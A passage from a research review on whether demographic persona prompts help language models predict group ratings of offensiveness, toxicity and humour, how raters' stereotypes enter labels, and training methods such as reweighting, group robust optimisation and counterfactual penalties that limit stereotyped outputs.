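
The real differences are also uncertain. In the sample from *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations*, about 9 of every 200 offensiveness ratings came from Black raters. If the same proportion held among the 251 people in Occhipinti and colleagues' offensiveness data, the 0.052 figure would describe only about a dozen people. Women supplied most of the ratings in that sample, so the finding of a false gender difference is more reliable.

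### More traits and different wording

Occhipinti and colleagues found that a fuller profile, naming both gender and race, did not produce better estimates. The largest loss in the study, 0.087, came from telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black woman when rating offensiveness.

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of up to nine rater traits on five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. It measured agreement with individual raters using a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. On toxicity, four of the five models did best with one to three traits. Mistral's kappa, for example, rose from 0.276 with no profile to 0.323 with the rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, four models did best with no profile, and adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

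The full set of traits was never the best choice, partly because the researchers reported the best combination of each size. Eight traits can form 28 pairs and 56 triples but only one full set, so the smaller sets had many more chances to score well by luck. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, because the researchers report a significant drop with the full set for most models on toxicity. But the finding doesn't establish that two or three traits are the right number for a new task.

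A builder also could not have picked the useful traits by looking at the human labels. There was no significant correlation between how strongly a trait predicted people's ratings and how well models did when the prompt named it. But each dataset had only five to nine traits, so the test could have detected only a very strong relationship.

On offensiveness, race was the only trait that improved any model's agreement, raising Qwen's kappa from 0.205 to 0.256. Both this gain and the harm that Occhipinti and colleagues found can be real, because Kamruzzaman and colleagues scored all raters together. White raters supplied about four-fifths of the offensiveness ratings in the sample from *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations*, so a small gain for them can outweigh a large loss for Black raters.

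The wording of the profile matters too. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of prompt for 15 combinations of race and gender on five instruction-tuned models. Some prompts addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some described a third person, and some presented the profile as answers in an interview. Each prompt conveyed the group by a plain description, by labelled categories, or only by a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez".

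When the models described themselves in these roles, prompts that simply described the group produced the most clichés. Models playing Black people used words like "resilience", and those playing nonwhite people in general emphasised "heritage". Some models switched language, mostly when playing Hispanic people. Surnames and the interview format reduced both the clichés and the language switching, and made the self-descriptions within each group more varied.

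Lutz and colleagues also compared the models' answers to survey questions with real answers from each group. For the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the interview format lowered the average Wasserstein distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt described the group explicitly. When surnames signalled the group instead, the distance stayed at 0.14, so names made the writing less stereotyped without making the opinions more accurate. Names can also mislead a model. One model portrayed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris, although the surname was meant to suggest a Black American.

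The interview format did not help on the rating tasks. When Occhipinti and colleagues used it, naming a group made the instruction-tuned models' match worse for all 16 groups, and the loss for Black raters grew from 0.027 to 0.035. Lutz and colleagues compared the total error of different prompts, while Occhipinti and colleagues compared interviews with and without a profile. An interview could therefore improve a model's answers overall even if adding the profile makes them worse. Anyone who adopts the format needs to test it on their own task, with and without the group.

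### When a model's estimate beats a few people's labels

The best argument for the method comes from Amin and colleagues, who asked the model what percentage of a group would call a comment toxic, rather than asking it to answer as one member of the group. They then compared its answer with the real percentage among women, men or non-binary people.

A small panel of the group's members also gives only a rough estimate of that percentage, with an expected squared error equal to its standard error squared. For a model's estimate, the expected squared error is

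bias² + variance

where the bias is its average error on that comment and the variance measures how much its answer changes from run to run. Instruction-tuned models give almost the same answer every time, so nearly all their error is bias. The model wins whenever its squared bias and variance add up to less than the panel's error.

On 120 online comments, a single GPT model estimate of women's labels was about as accurate as the average of labels from three to five women. Such an estimate is useful but not very precise, since a panel of five can easily be off by 20 percentage points. A larger panel would be more accurate and also show who disagreed.

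The models also did better than people who guessed how a group would answer. Averaging more guesses helps only up to a point, because people make some of the same mistakes. If one person's guess has bias μ and variance V, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of γ, the average of k guesses has an expected squared error of

μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. Participants in this study tended to underestimate how many members of a group would find a comment toxic, and women were especially inaccurate when guessing for men.

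A low error doesn't prove that the model has learned anything about the group. Women and men agree about most comments, so a model that judges the text well will come close for both. Amin and colleagues checked this by calculating the real difference between two groups on each comment and correlating it with the predicted difference. For women and men, the correlation was 0.34 for the best model and 0.27 for people guessing about their own gender, which were not significantly different. For men and non-binary people, it was 0.31 for people guessing about their own group but below 0.08 for several models, including GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning setting. With less reasoning, GPT-5.1 did about as well as people.

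These correlations are all low, partly because the real differences are hard to measure. About 54 women and 54 men rated each comment. If 60% of each group would call a comment toxic, chance alone typically produces a difference of 9 percentage points between the two samples.

Written reasoning sometimes made the estimates worse. Qwen3 32B had to estimate how many non-binary people would find a comment containing the line "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic. It reasoned that the comment targeted men, not non-binary people, and estimated 42%. The real figure was 89%. Amin and colleagues call this *criterion drift*, because the model switched from estimating what people would say to applying a different rule. The same tendency could make estimates more accurate when a model's usual estimates were too high.

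Instruction tuning had mixed effects. For women's ratings, it cut the variance of Gemma 3 12B's estimates from 0.033 to 0.001 but increased the size of its average bias from 0.009 to 0.098. Amin and colleagues suggest that safety training may raise toxicity estimates, which would also fit the upward shifts that Occhipinti and colleagues found on offensiveness.

The two studies are compatible. Amin and colleagues show that a model can estimate a group's average more accurately than labels from a few of its members can. Occhipinti and colleagues show that naming the group in the prompt often adds nothing to such an estimate or makes it worse. For example, a model can come close to women's average rating of a comment because it judges the comment well, and it would come just as close if the prompt didn't mention women.

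### Conditions for using it

Demographic prompting is most defensible for estimating the average view of a large, well-documented group when the builder could otherwise afford only a few labels. It is not suitable for predicting one person's label, because that person's past labels are much better evidence.

Researchers should be more cautious when they ask a model to answer as a member of a narrower group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot replies, all 16 models that Amin and colleagues tested became less accurate as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But several models were more accurate for young men with little education than for young people in general. The size of a group is therefore only a rough guide to how well a model will represent it, and the only reliable check is to compare the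 model's answers with real ratings.

That check has to include the same prompt without the group. If naming the group doesn't bring the estimate closer to the group's own ratings, the builder should leave the group out of the prompt. The builder should also compare the predicted difference between groups with the real one, because estimates can move closer to each group's ratings and still get the direction of the difference wrong.

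The group's own ratings can also correct the model's estimates. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations* used 200 human ratings per run to correct GPT-5.2's average offensiveness ratings for three age groups. It applied the same kind of correction that Kostikova and colleagues used on the parliamentary debates. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Age of raters | No group named | Group named | Corrected with human ratings |
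|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 14.1 | 13.1 | 2.4 |
| 35–49 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| 50 and over | 27.9 | 28.4 | 5.6 |

Naming the group changed the error by less than one point in each case, while the correction removed about four-fifths of the error. Only about 22 of the 200 ratings came from people over 50. The comparison slightly favours the corrected figures, because the 200 ratings were among the 1,000 used to define the right answer. Across the eight models in that study, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, results from prompts with a profile varied more than those from any other kind of prompt and were often the worst.

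Collecting more ratings from the groups that the model represented worst lowered the error for people over 50 only slightly, to 5.2 points, and raised the average error across the three age groups from 3.9 to 6.0. Spreading the ratings evenly is therefore safer unless the builder cares mainly about one poorly represented group.

Amin and colleagues accept that some decisions need the direct participation of the people they affect, however accurate the estimate. For instance, a moderation team deciding which jokes about disabled people to remove can't claim to have consulted disabled people if it only asked a model to answer as a disabled person.

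These studies mostly tested offensiveness, toxicity and politeness, and none tested sarcasm or humour. A model's assumptions about how a group judges offensiveness, for example, may differ from its assumptions about what that group finds funny. Anyone building a system that handles jokes will need to collect at least some ratings from the groups concerned before relying on any profile.

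## When the human judgements themselves carry stereotypes

Human ratings can correct a model's false assumptions about a group, but raters also make assumptions about groups, and a model that predicts their ratings accurately will reproduce those assumptions.

### How raters' stereotypes get into labels

Davani, Atari and colleagues reported early evidence in *Hatred is in the Eye of the Annotator* (2020) that hate-speech classifiers learn stereotypes from people's labels. In their fuller study, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), they looked for stereotypes in individual raters' labels, majority labels and classifiers.

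In a study of individual raters, 857 American adults scored how friendly, helpful, peaceful and intelligent a typical member of each of eight groups was, on a scale from 1 to 8. The groups included women, Muslims, immigrants and liberals. The same adults then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, as hate speech or not. Raters applied 3% more hate-speech labels to posts about a group for each extra point of intelligence they gave it. A rater who gave a group the top score would therefore apply about 23% more of these labels than one who gave it the lowest. The other three traits, averaged into a "warmth" score, made no significant difference.

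Raters seemed less likely to notice attacks on people they viewed less favourably. The effect is small, and the researchers had chosen posts that earlier raters had disagreed on, where prejudice can change a label more easily than on clear-cut posts.

The majority labels showed the reverse pattern. They came from 27,665 Gab posts that trained research assistants had labelled. Davani and colleagues estimated society's stereotypes by measuring how closely a group's name was related to words for competence in Wikipedia text. Posts about the groups most closely related to competence were *less* likely to have the majority label "hate speech". Perhaps the assistants, who were mostly young, educated and liberal, had learned to watch for attacks on marginalised groups. Or perhaps Gab users attack those groups more often, in which case the labels are accurate.

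The researchers then trained three kinds of classifier on these labels, a hundred times each. All three raised more false alarms about groups associated in language with less warmth and competence. BERT's false alarm rate ranged from 3% for posts mentioning "Buddhist" to 100% for posts mentioning "bisexual". The pattern for missed hate speech differed between the classifiers.

These false alarms can't be direct copies of the raters' prejudice, because each one contradicts the majority label. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes a likelier cause. If a group's name appears mostly in abusive training examples, a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse, even if every label is fair. The evidence that raters' stereotypes affect their labels is therefore stronger than the evidence that classifiers inherit those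 stereotypes from the labels.

### Racist remarks and dialect

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured raters' beliefs directly in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist each of 15 posts was. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. Participants then answered questions about their attitudes, including a set that measured racist beliefs, such as denying racial inequality or resenting minorities.

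| Posts | Attitude of the rater | Rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Racist beliefs | Racist | −0.57 |
| Anti-Black | Support for free offensive speech | Racist | −0.47 |
| African American English | Racist beliefs | Racist | 0.09 |
| Swearing | Traditional values | Offensive | 0.25 |

Based on the squared correlations, racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in raters' judgements of how racist the anti-Black posts were, but less than 1% of the variation for the posts in African American English. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that raters with racist beliefs overlook racism than that they object to the dialect. White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts.

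The correlation may be large partly because the attitude score and the rating measure some of the same opinion. For example, one of the anti-Black posts reads "Where is white history month?", and a person who denies racial inequality will probably not call that racist.

Sap and colleagues also ran a study that resembled ordinary data collection, with 571 posts, 173 raters and six ratings per post. Raters with more racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings, though the effect was weaker. Conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive and racist, but in this study some of those posts also contained swearing or slurs. The link between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings of these posts narrowly missed statistical significance.

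*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2019 experiment that provides better evidence on dialect. Classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. When the researchers told raters a tweet's likely dialect, the raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweets were the same, so some of the original labels must have come from raters misreading the dialect.

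Recent studies confirm that raters' background can matter but don't repeat these tests of belief. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links sharply divided toxicity labels to raters' ethnicity in all but one of its datasets. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analyses about 45,000 ratings from a large hate-speech collection and finds almost no difference in average scores between white raters (0.07) and other raters (0.03), on a scale with a standard deviation of 2.3. That scale adjusts for how strict each rater is, which could hide a real difference. The paper does find that the two groups differ in which wording goes with a high score.

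Such differences may also affect commercial systems. Sap and colleagues compared their raters' judgements with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and the researchers call the comparison a pilot study.

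### A benchmark made of people's stereotypes

On most tasks, prejudice accounts for only part of a rater's answer, but in *PBBQ* (Farsi, Bali and colleagues, 2025) the human answers are themselves judgements about stereotypes. The researchers asked 250 Persian speakers whether they had heard or believed each of 307 stereotypes. They then built 37,742 test questions from the stereotypes with an acceptance rate above 60%.

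Each question describes two people from different groups and asks, for instance, which of them did something bad. The possible answers are the stereotyped person, the other person and "unknown". The ambiguous version leaves out who did it, so "unknown" is correct and naming the stereotyped person is a stereotyped output.

Farsi and colleagues then compared the models with people. They computed the KL divergence between the share of people who agreed with the stereotypes and the probability that each model gave to the stereotyped person, leaving out "unknown". A lower divergence means that the model reproduces people's stereotypes more closely. If 70% of people agree with a stereotype, for example, a model gets a perfect score by giving the stereotyped person a 70% probability, although nothing in the text supports that choice.

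The scores show less than this reasoning suggests. The table gives scores for four of the eight models, all on ambiguous questions. The bias score is the average difference between the log-probabilities of the stereotyped person and the other person, so 0 means no preference.

| Model | Divergence from people | Bias score | Correctly answered "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maral | 0.082 | 0.002 | 23% |
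| GPT-4o | 0.165 | 0.062 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.240 | 0.127 | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.244 | 0.027 | 77% |

Maral, a model adapted to Persian, came closest to the human answers, and Farsi and colleagues conclude that the Persian models reproduce human biases more closely. But Maral answered almost at random, and its bias score was practically zero. If 70% of respondents agree with a stereotype, choosing at random between the two people also gives a divergence of 0.082. Maral may therefore have scored well only because random answers are never very far from a 70–30 split.

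The measure also ignores the best feature of GPT-4o's answers: it nearly always chose "unknown". People and models also answered different questions. The survey asked whether a general statement was true, while the models had to guess which of two individuals had done something. A person can accept a generalisation and still refuse to make that guess.

*Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (Liu and Chu, 2025) uses "alignment with humans" to mean recognising a stereotype, which is almost the opposite of *PBBQ*, where a model close to people shares the stereotype. Liu and Chu showed 12 models biased scenarios and counted a model as misaligned whenever it called one unbiased. The misalignment rate ranged from 3% for DeepSeek-R1 to 33% for Llama 3.1 8B. Since every scenario was biased, a model that called everything biased would also have scored perfectly. Anyone who reads that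 a model "matches human judgement" on stereotypes needs to check whether the researchers measured recognising stereotypes or sharing them.

### Do stereotyped jokes score as funnier?

Jokes are one way people pass on stereotypes. Farsi and colleagues cite a study of jokes in Iran in which 82% were ethnic jokes, mostly about minorities.

Dogra and colleagues tested whether automatic scorers prefer jokes of this kind, using the 10,000 neutral joke openings described earlier. Each of their six models completed every opening five times, with and without an instruction to imitate one of 50 famous comedians. In one completion, a small OLMo model punned on two meanings of "bar" (a standard and a pub) and relied on the stereotype that Irish people drink.

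The researchers used one language model to rate how stereotyped and how toxic each joke was, and another, trained on Reddit jokes, to score how funny it was. For each opening, they kept only the completion with the highest humour score. The paper's abstract reports that stereotyped or toxic jokes scored 10 to 21% higher, but only individual models showed rises that large. Averaged over all six models, the score rose by about 7%, from 0.834 for jokes without stereotypes to 0.891 for strongly stereotyped ones. The rise from non-toxic to severely toxic jokes was also about 7%.

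Even 7% is hard to interpret, because the scorer predicts the logarithm of a joke's upvotes plus one. With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.834 to 0.891 is the difference between 1.3 and 1.4 upvotes. The scorer's predictions also correlated with real upvotes at only about 0.5, so they explained a quarter of the variation. Upvotes show what one Reddit community liked rather than what people in general find funny.

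Dogra and colleagues argue that the comparison is nearly causal, because each opening had several completions, so a stereotyped completion could be compared with a harmless one for the same opening. But they kept only one completion per opening from each model, so the stereotyped and harmless completions mostly came from different openings. Some openings may lead to jokes that are both funnier and more stereotyped.

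A language model that labelled the jokes "not funny", "amusing" or "hilarious" gave a similar but uneven result. It called 81% of the strongly stereotyped jokes hilarious, compared with 68% of the subtly stereotyped ones and 69% of those without stereotypes. But strongly stereotyped jokes made up 18% of both the hilarious and the unfunny jokes, and a smaller share of the amusing ones. The model also rated funniness and stereotypes using the same kind of prompt, so a general tendency to give high ratings could explain part of the link between the two.

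Humour scores also varied with the type of stereotype. Among jokes by one of the OLMo models, those with gender stereotypes had the highest average score, 0.780. Jokes with religious stereotypes scored 0.747, about the same as jokes that mentioned a group without stereotyping it (0.746). Jokes with racial stereotypes scored 0.612, lower than jokes that mentioned no group (0.669), so this model's stereotyped jokes did not score higher in general.

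Imitating comedians raised the share of stereotyped jokes from 55% to 59% as measured by a trained classifier, but only from 58% to 59% as measured by the language model judge. Some of the comedians were known for edgy material, so part of the increase may be accurate imitation.

### How picking the funniest joke strengthens the effect

A scorer's small preference for stereotyped jokes can have a larger effect on which jokes people see. Suppose 20% of a model's jokes are stereotyped, and a scorer gives its top mark to 30% of the stereotyped jokes and 15% of the others. If the builder generates a single joke, it has a 20% chance of being stereotyped. If the builder generates five and picks one with the top mark whenever there is one, the chance rises to 27%. With twenty jokes, it rises to 33%, although the model hasn't changed.

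With finer scores, the effect can keep growing as the builder generates more jokes. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and stereotyped jokes score half a standard deviation higher on average. A stereotyped joke is then 1.9 times as likely as another joke to score more than one standard deviation above the other jokes' average, and 4.6 times as likely to score more than three above it. The winning score tends to rise as the builder generates more candidates, so the winner is more likely to be a stereotyped joke.

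Reward training pushes in the same direction and also changes the model. Under the formula given earlier for a reward-trained model, a score gap of 0.057 (0.834 versus 0.891) would multiply the odds of a strongly stereotyped joke, relative to one without stereotypes, by exp(0.057β), or about 1.8 when β = 10. This assumes that all jokes of the same kind get the same score. Dogra and colleagues did not train any models on the scores, and they compared the scores of the selected jokes rather than how common stereotypes were before and after selection. Their "bias amplification loop" is therefore a plausible prediction that still needs a direct test.

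### What people found funny, and what a polite request changed

If people share the scorers' preference, a better scorer will not remove it. Dogra and colleagues checked whether people do share it, using satirical headlines that language models had written and people had rated as funny or not.

| Model that wrote the headlines | Stereotyped, among funny | Stereotyped, among unfunny |
|---|---|---|
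| ChatGPT-3.5 | 20.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4 | 20.5% | 9.1% |
| Mistral | 23.5% | 15.4% |

For all three models, funny headlines were stereotyped more often than unfunny ones, but the percentages imply only 82 to 99 headlines per model. Across the models, that works out to 25 of 117 funny headlines and 21 of 158 unfunny ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The toxicity results for the same headlines are unusable because the detector also rated about 82% of the original, serious news headlines as toxic.

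The researchers also asked two models, one from the OLMo family and one from the Mistral family, to complete the jokes "without being offensive". The stereotype rate fell from 61% to 52% for the OLMo model and from 61% to 44% for the Mistral model. Toxicity fell by only one or two percentage points. The researchers suggest that harmful humour is partly built into what the models have learned about jokes.

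Other explanations are possible. The openings came from stereotyped jokes, so many may lead naturally to a stereotyped punchline. The instruction also mentioned offence, not stereotypes, and a model can easily treat a mild cliché about husbands as inoffensive. False alarms from the detector would also make the improvement look smaller. If it caught 90% of the stereotyped jokes but also flagged 30% of the harmless ones, the true rate would have fallen from about 51% to 36% in one comparison and to 23% in the other. Asking for inoffensive jokes clearly helps, but a builder can't rely on it alone.

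The predictability of the punchlines gives only mixed support for the idea that stereotypes are built in. Strongly stereotyped punchlines were slightly more predictable than harmless ones for the OLMo models, but slightly less predictable for the other three models. Dogra and colleagues acknowledge that stereotypes may be predictable in any kind of text, not just jokes.

Generated images are similarly uneven across types of stereotype. In *Humor as a window into generative AI bias*, Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025) asked ChatGPT to make images "funnier" and examined 600 images from 150 prompts. According to PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases*, stereotyped portrayals of age, body weight and visual impairment became more prominent, while racial and gender minorities appeared less often. Perhaps the developers had guarded against jokes about race and gender,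 which the researchers call politically sensitive traits, but not about old or heavy people. Tests only for racism and sexism would miss the increase in other stereotypes. The drop in minorities is not necessarily an improvement either, because a model can avoid stereotyping people by leaving them out.

### Which disagreements a model should reproduce

Researchers who agree that labels can carry prejudice still disagree about whose judgements a model should reproduce, and some would keep everyone's. Xu and colleagues, as described earlier, value human variation for its own sake. Keeping every judgement also makes forecasts more accurate. A comedy writer who wants to know how an audience will take a joke about Irish drinkers needs a forecast that includes the people who will laugh at the cliché. It also means the builder doesn't have to decide whose views are legitimate, which is hard. Davani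 and colleagues found that trained assistants and ordinary raters leaned in opposite directions, so replacing the public with experts may only replace one leaning with another.

Predicting stereotyped judgements becomes harmful when a system acts on the predictions. If a system hides every post that a third of readers would call offensive, and those readers misread a dialect, it will hide inoffensive posts by people who speak that dialect.

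Others would therefore give most weight to the people a text targets, who bear the harm and often understand the remark better. Sap and colleagues urge developers to shift power towards the targets of oppression. *ModelCitizens* (2025) collects the labels this requires. Its 828 raters, who included both members of the targeted group and outsiders, judged the toxicity of posts about eight groups, seeing each post first on its own and then with added context. Pandya and colleagues suggest that, for sexism, how the receiver might see a post can be more useful than what the sender intended.

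But members of a group often disagree with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that attitudes vary within a community towards slurs that some of its members have reclaimed as friendly terms. Choosing raters by group is also an indirect way of choosing people who will notice an attack. In the 15-post study, Black raters found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5). That difference is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1, whereas offensiveness ratings had a correlation of −0.51 with racist beliefs. Much sarcasm, such as "Wow, what dedication", has no target group, so choosing raters by group doesn't help with it.

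A third option is to write down a standard and keep only the disagreements consistent with it. This is Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive approach, and people can still object to its rules. The standard can vary with the task. Pandya and colleagues contrast a Twitch stream whose hosts tolerate no sexism with a large social network that removes a post only when most users would call it sexist. A single dissenting vote that something is sexist might be enough to remove it from the stream but not from the network.

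Written standards don't guarantee fair labels, however. Sap and colleagues point out that researchers found bias against African American English even in datasets whose raters had followed detailed definitions. Someone also has to choose the standard, and that choice can affect a model more than it affects the labels. In Pandya and colleagues' test set, 31% of posts counted as sexist when they used each post's majority label, and 34% when they used the least popular, or minority, label. But BERT classified 31% of the posts as sexist after training on majority labels and 43% after training on minority labels, while RoBERTa classified 28% and 49% as sexist.

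How to handle stereotyped judgements depends on what the system does. A model that forecasts reactions should keep every sincere view, including prejudiced ones, and its builder should describe the output as a forecast. A system that removes posts or writes jokes needs a stated standard, applied either during training or afterwards. The people targeted by such remarks should help write the standard, because outsiders may not see what a remark means to them.

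### Telling prejudice from an unwelcome view

Builders can use any rule against prejudiced labels to justify discarding opinions they merely dislike. The double meaning of "bias", explained earlier, makes this easier. In the data from Sap and colleagues, people with traditional values found swearing more offensive. That is a matter of taste, not a belief about a social group, but a filter that removed raters for "biased" attitudes could remove these people too. Similarly, someone who strongly supports free speech may call few posts racist without being prejudiced.

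A correlation between raters' beliefs and their labels therefore can't show which labels are wrong. Changing one thing and asking the same rater again gives better evidence. If a rater finds a joke harmless about one group but offensive about another, and nothing else in the joke justifies the difference, the rater is applying a double standard. If a rater withdraws the label "offensive" after learning that a tweet is in African American English, the original label came from a misunderstanding. Both tests rely on the rater's own judgements, so the builder doesn't have to decide in advance which opinions are acceptable.

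Some raters will pass both tests and still hold views that the builder rejects. A person who finds every joke about every group harmless, for example, is consistent. A moderation team may overrule that person because its standard differs, but it should keep the original label and record the decision as a policy choice, since the person has not made an error.

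## Training for both aims at once

One way to match human judgement while limiting stereotypes is to keep prejudiced labels but override them with a stated policy. Developers can also intervene earlier, by changing how much weight each rater gets, what training penalises or which outputs the system keeps.

### Rebalancing the raters

The easiest problem to correct is a pool of raters whose make-up differs from that of the population the model should represent. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, borrow a correction from opinion surveys. Every rater in group s gets the weight

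w_s = P_s / S_s

where P_s is the group's share of the population and S_s its share of the raters. Suppose groups A and B are equally common in the population, but A supplies six of the nine labels for each tweet and B only three. The weights are 0.75 and 1.5, or 1 and 2 after rescaling, so the builder simply copies every label from group B once. If two of the six A raters and two of the three B raters call a tweet offensive, the soft label rises from 0.44 to 0.50.

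Eckman and colleagues tested this on 3,000 tweets with simulated raters, half of whom were quicker to call a tweet offensive than the other half. When the quicker type was underrepresented, a RoBERTa model's error in the predicted share of "offensive" labels grew as the difference between the two types increased. Copying labels reduced the error to about the level seen with a balanced panel. F1 scores hardly differed between the models, so checking F1 alone would not have revealed the error or the improvement. For hate speech, which made up only 17% of the labels, copying clearly helped only on tweets that had split the raters almost evenly.

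In the simulation, the B raters in the pool behaved like group B as a whole by design. Real recruits may not, and copying doubles the influence of whoever happened to sign up. Copying also adds no information. Nine labels with these weights give an estimate about as precise as eight equally weighted ones. Rebalancing does not remove prejudice either. If a prejudice is common in the population, labels that represent the population better will contain more of it.

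### Protecting the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group of raters has little effect on the result. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* instead minimises the loss of whichever group the model serves worst. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) writes the objective as

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} loss_θ(i)

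where θ stands for the model's parameters and n_g for the number of examples in group g. In practice, as *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) explains, training minimises a weighted sum of the groups' losses and keeps raising the weights of the groups with the largest losses.

Suppose 90% of the labels come from a group in which 80% of people hear sarcasm in a certain type of reply, and the other 10% come from a group in which 40% do. A model given only the text learns the overall share, 0.76. If training instead minimises the larger of the two squared errors, measured against each group's share, the prediction moves to 0.6. This is more accurate for the small group and less accurate for the large one, but it is 0.2 away from both. A model that also receives information about the rater could predict 0.8 for the large group and 0.4 for the small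 one.

Disagreement within a group can distort the compromise. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that if one group's labels are much noisier, the method can't equalise the losses unless the model overfits to the noise. In the example, scoring the prediction against individual labels instead of each group's share moves the best compromise from 0.6 to 0.5. The small group is more evenly split, which adds to its loss whatever the model predicts, so training gives it more weight. Scoring against each group's soft label avoids this, but requires enough raters per group to estimate that label well.

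Large models can fit nearly every training example, so no group has a high training loss, yet they still do badly on new examples from the small group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) found this problem and stresses the need for regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. It also cites evidence that reweighting examples has little effect on neural networks without regularisation. Contradictory labels on the same text are partly an exception, because a text-only model can't fit them all, so the weights still change its best prediction.

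The builder also has to specify the groups, which need not be demographic. Lowmanstone and colleagues define minorities by their opinions and labelling behaviour, partly because of concerns about using demographic data to predict what people do.

### Penalising a gap between two versions of a text

Neither method addresses a prejudice that most raters share. To address it, a builder can penalise the model for treating two versions of a text differently.

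In an invented example, raters call a reply offensive 60% of the time when its author uses one dialect and 30% of the time when its author uses another. The model predicts p_1 and p_2 for the two versions and minimises

(p_1 − 0.6)² + (p_2 − 0.3)² + λ(p_1 − p_2)²

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty pulls the predictions together by equal amounts, so their average stays at 0.45. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

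p_1 − p_2 = 0.3 / (1 + 2λ)

With no penalty, the gap between the two predictions is 0.3. With a penalty weight of 1, the model predicts 50% and 40%, so the gap is 0.1. As the weight grows, both predictions approach 45%.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why the raters' labels differed. If the two versions mean the same thing and the raters misread the first dialect, both predictions should be 30%. A weight of 1 lowers the first from 60% to 50% but raises the second from 30% to 40%, and no weight brings both to 30%. If instead the reply contains a word that is an insult in the first dialect and harmless in the second, then 60% and 30% were correct, and the penalty has made both predictions wrong.

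The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the original gap was prejudice or a real difference in meaning. Telling them apart requires new evidence, such as from people who speak the dialect, or from the same raters after they learn which dialect it is. If the raters did misread the reply, their corrected labels are also a better training target than anything the penalty can produce.

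Garg and colleagues applied a penalty like this to classifiers of toxic comments. During training they swapped identity words at random, such as "gay" for "straight", and added

λ |g(x) − g(x′)|

to the loss, where g is the logit for "toxic" and x′ is the swapped version of comment x. They also tried adding the swapped comments to the training data with their original labels. The table shows the average gap in predicted toxicity between a comment and its swapped versions.

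| Training | Nontoxic comments | Toxic comments | Nontoxic, new identity words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 |
| Swapped comments added | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 |
| Penalty, weight 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.078 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.084 |
| Penalty, weight 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

The penalty almost eliminated the gap for the 35 words used in training without worsening the overall ranking of toxic comments above nontoxic ones, but it barely reduced the gap for words not used in training. The scores also converged from both sides, as in the invented example. With a weight of 5, "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.14, while "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.14.

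The near-zero gap on toxic comments is a concern, since some comments are toxic because of the group they name. Among comments with identity words, the model with a penalty weight of 5 missed 83 toxic ones that the ordinary model had caught. In 27 of these, swapping the group would have changed the meaning. It caught only 20 toxic comments that the ordinary model had missed, and swapping the group would not have changed the meaning of any of them.

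Garg and colleagues tried applying the penalty only to nontoxic comments, where such cases are rarer. This hardly helped, since the gap on toxic comments still fell to 0.029. The model had learned nearly the same internal representation for all the identity words, so it could no longer distinguish the groups in any comment. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* instead drops swaps that make a sentence less likely, then applies the penalty to the rest. But this filtering won't prevent the same side effect if the remaining swaps also make the identity words interchangeable inside the model.

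Later results are also mixed. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that adding swapped comments made classifiers fairer overall but widened the gap on toxic comments. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to pairs of tweets with the same intent in standard American English and African American English. Fine-tuning narrowed the difference in how models rated the writers on half of the traits tested, but the difference grew significantly on several flattering traits, including intelligence and sophistication. A builder who uses a penalty therefore has to measure each trait and each kind of comment separately.

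### Fine-tuning towards a chosen distribution

Models that write text also raise a question of proportion, such as how many of the nurses in a hundred stories should be men. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, let the builder choose the proportion and train the model to match it.

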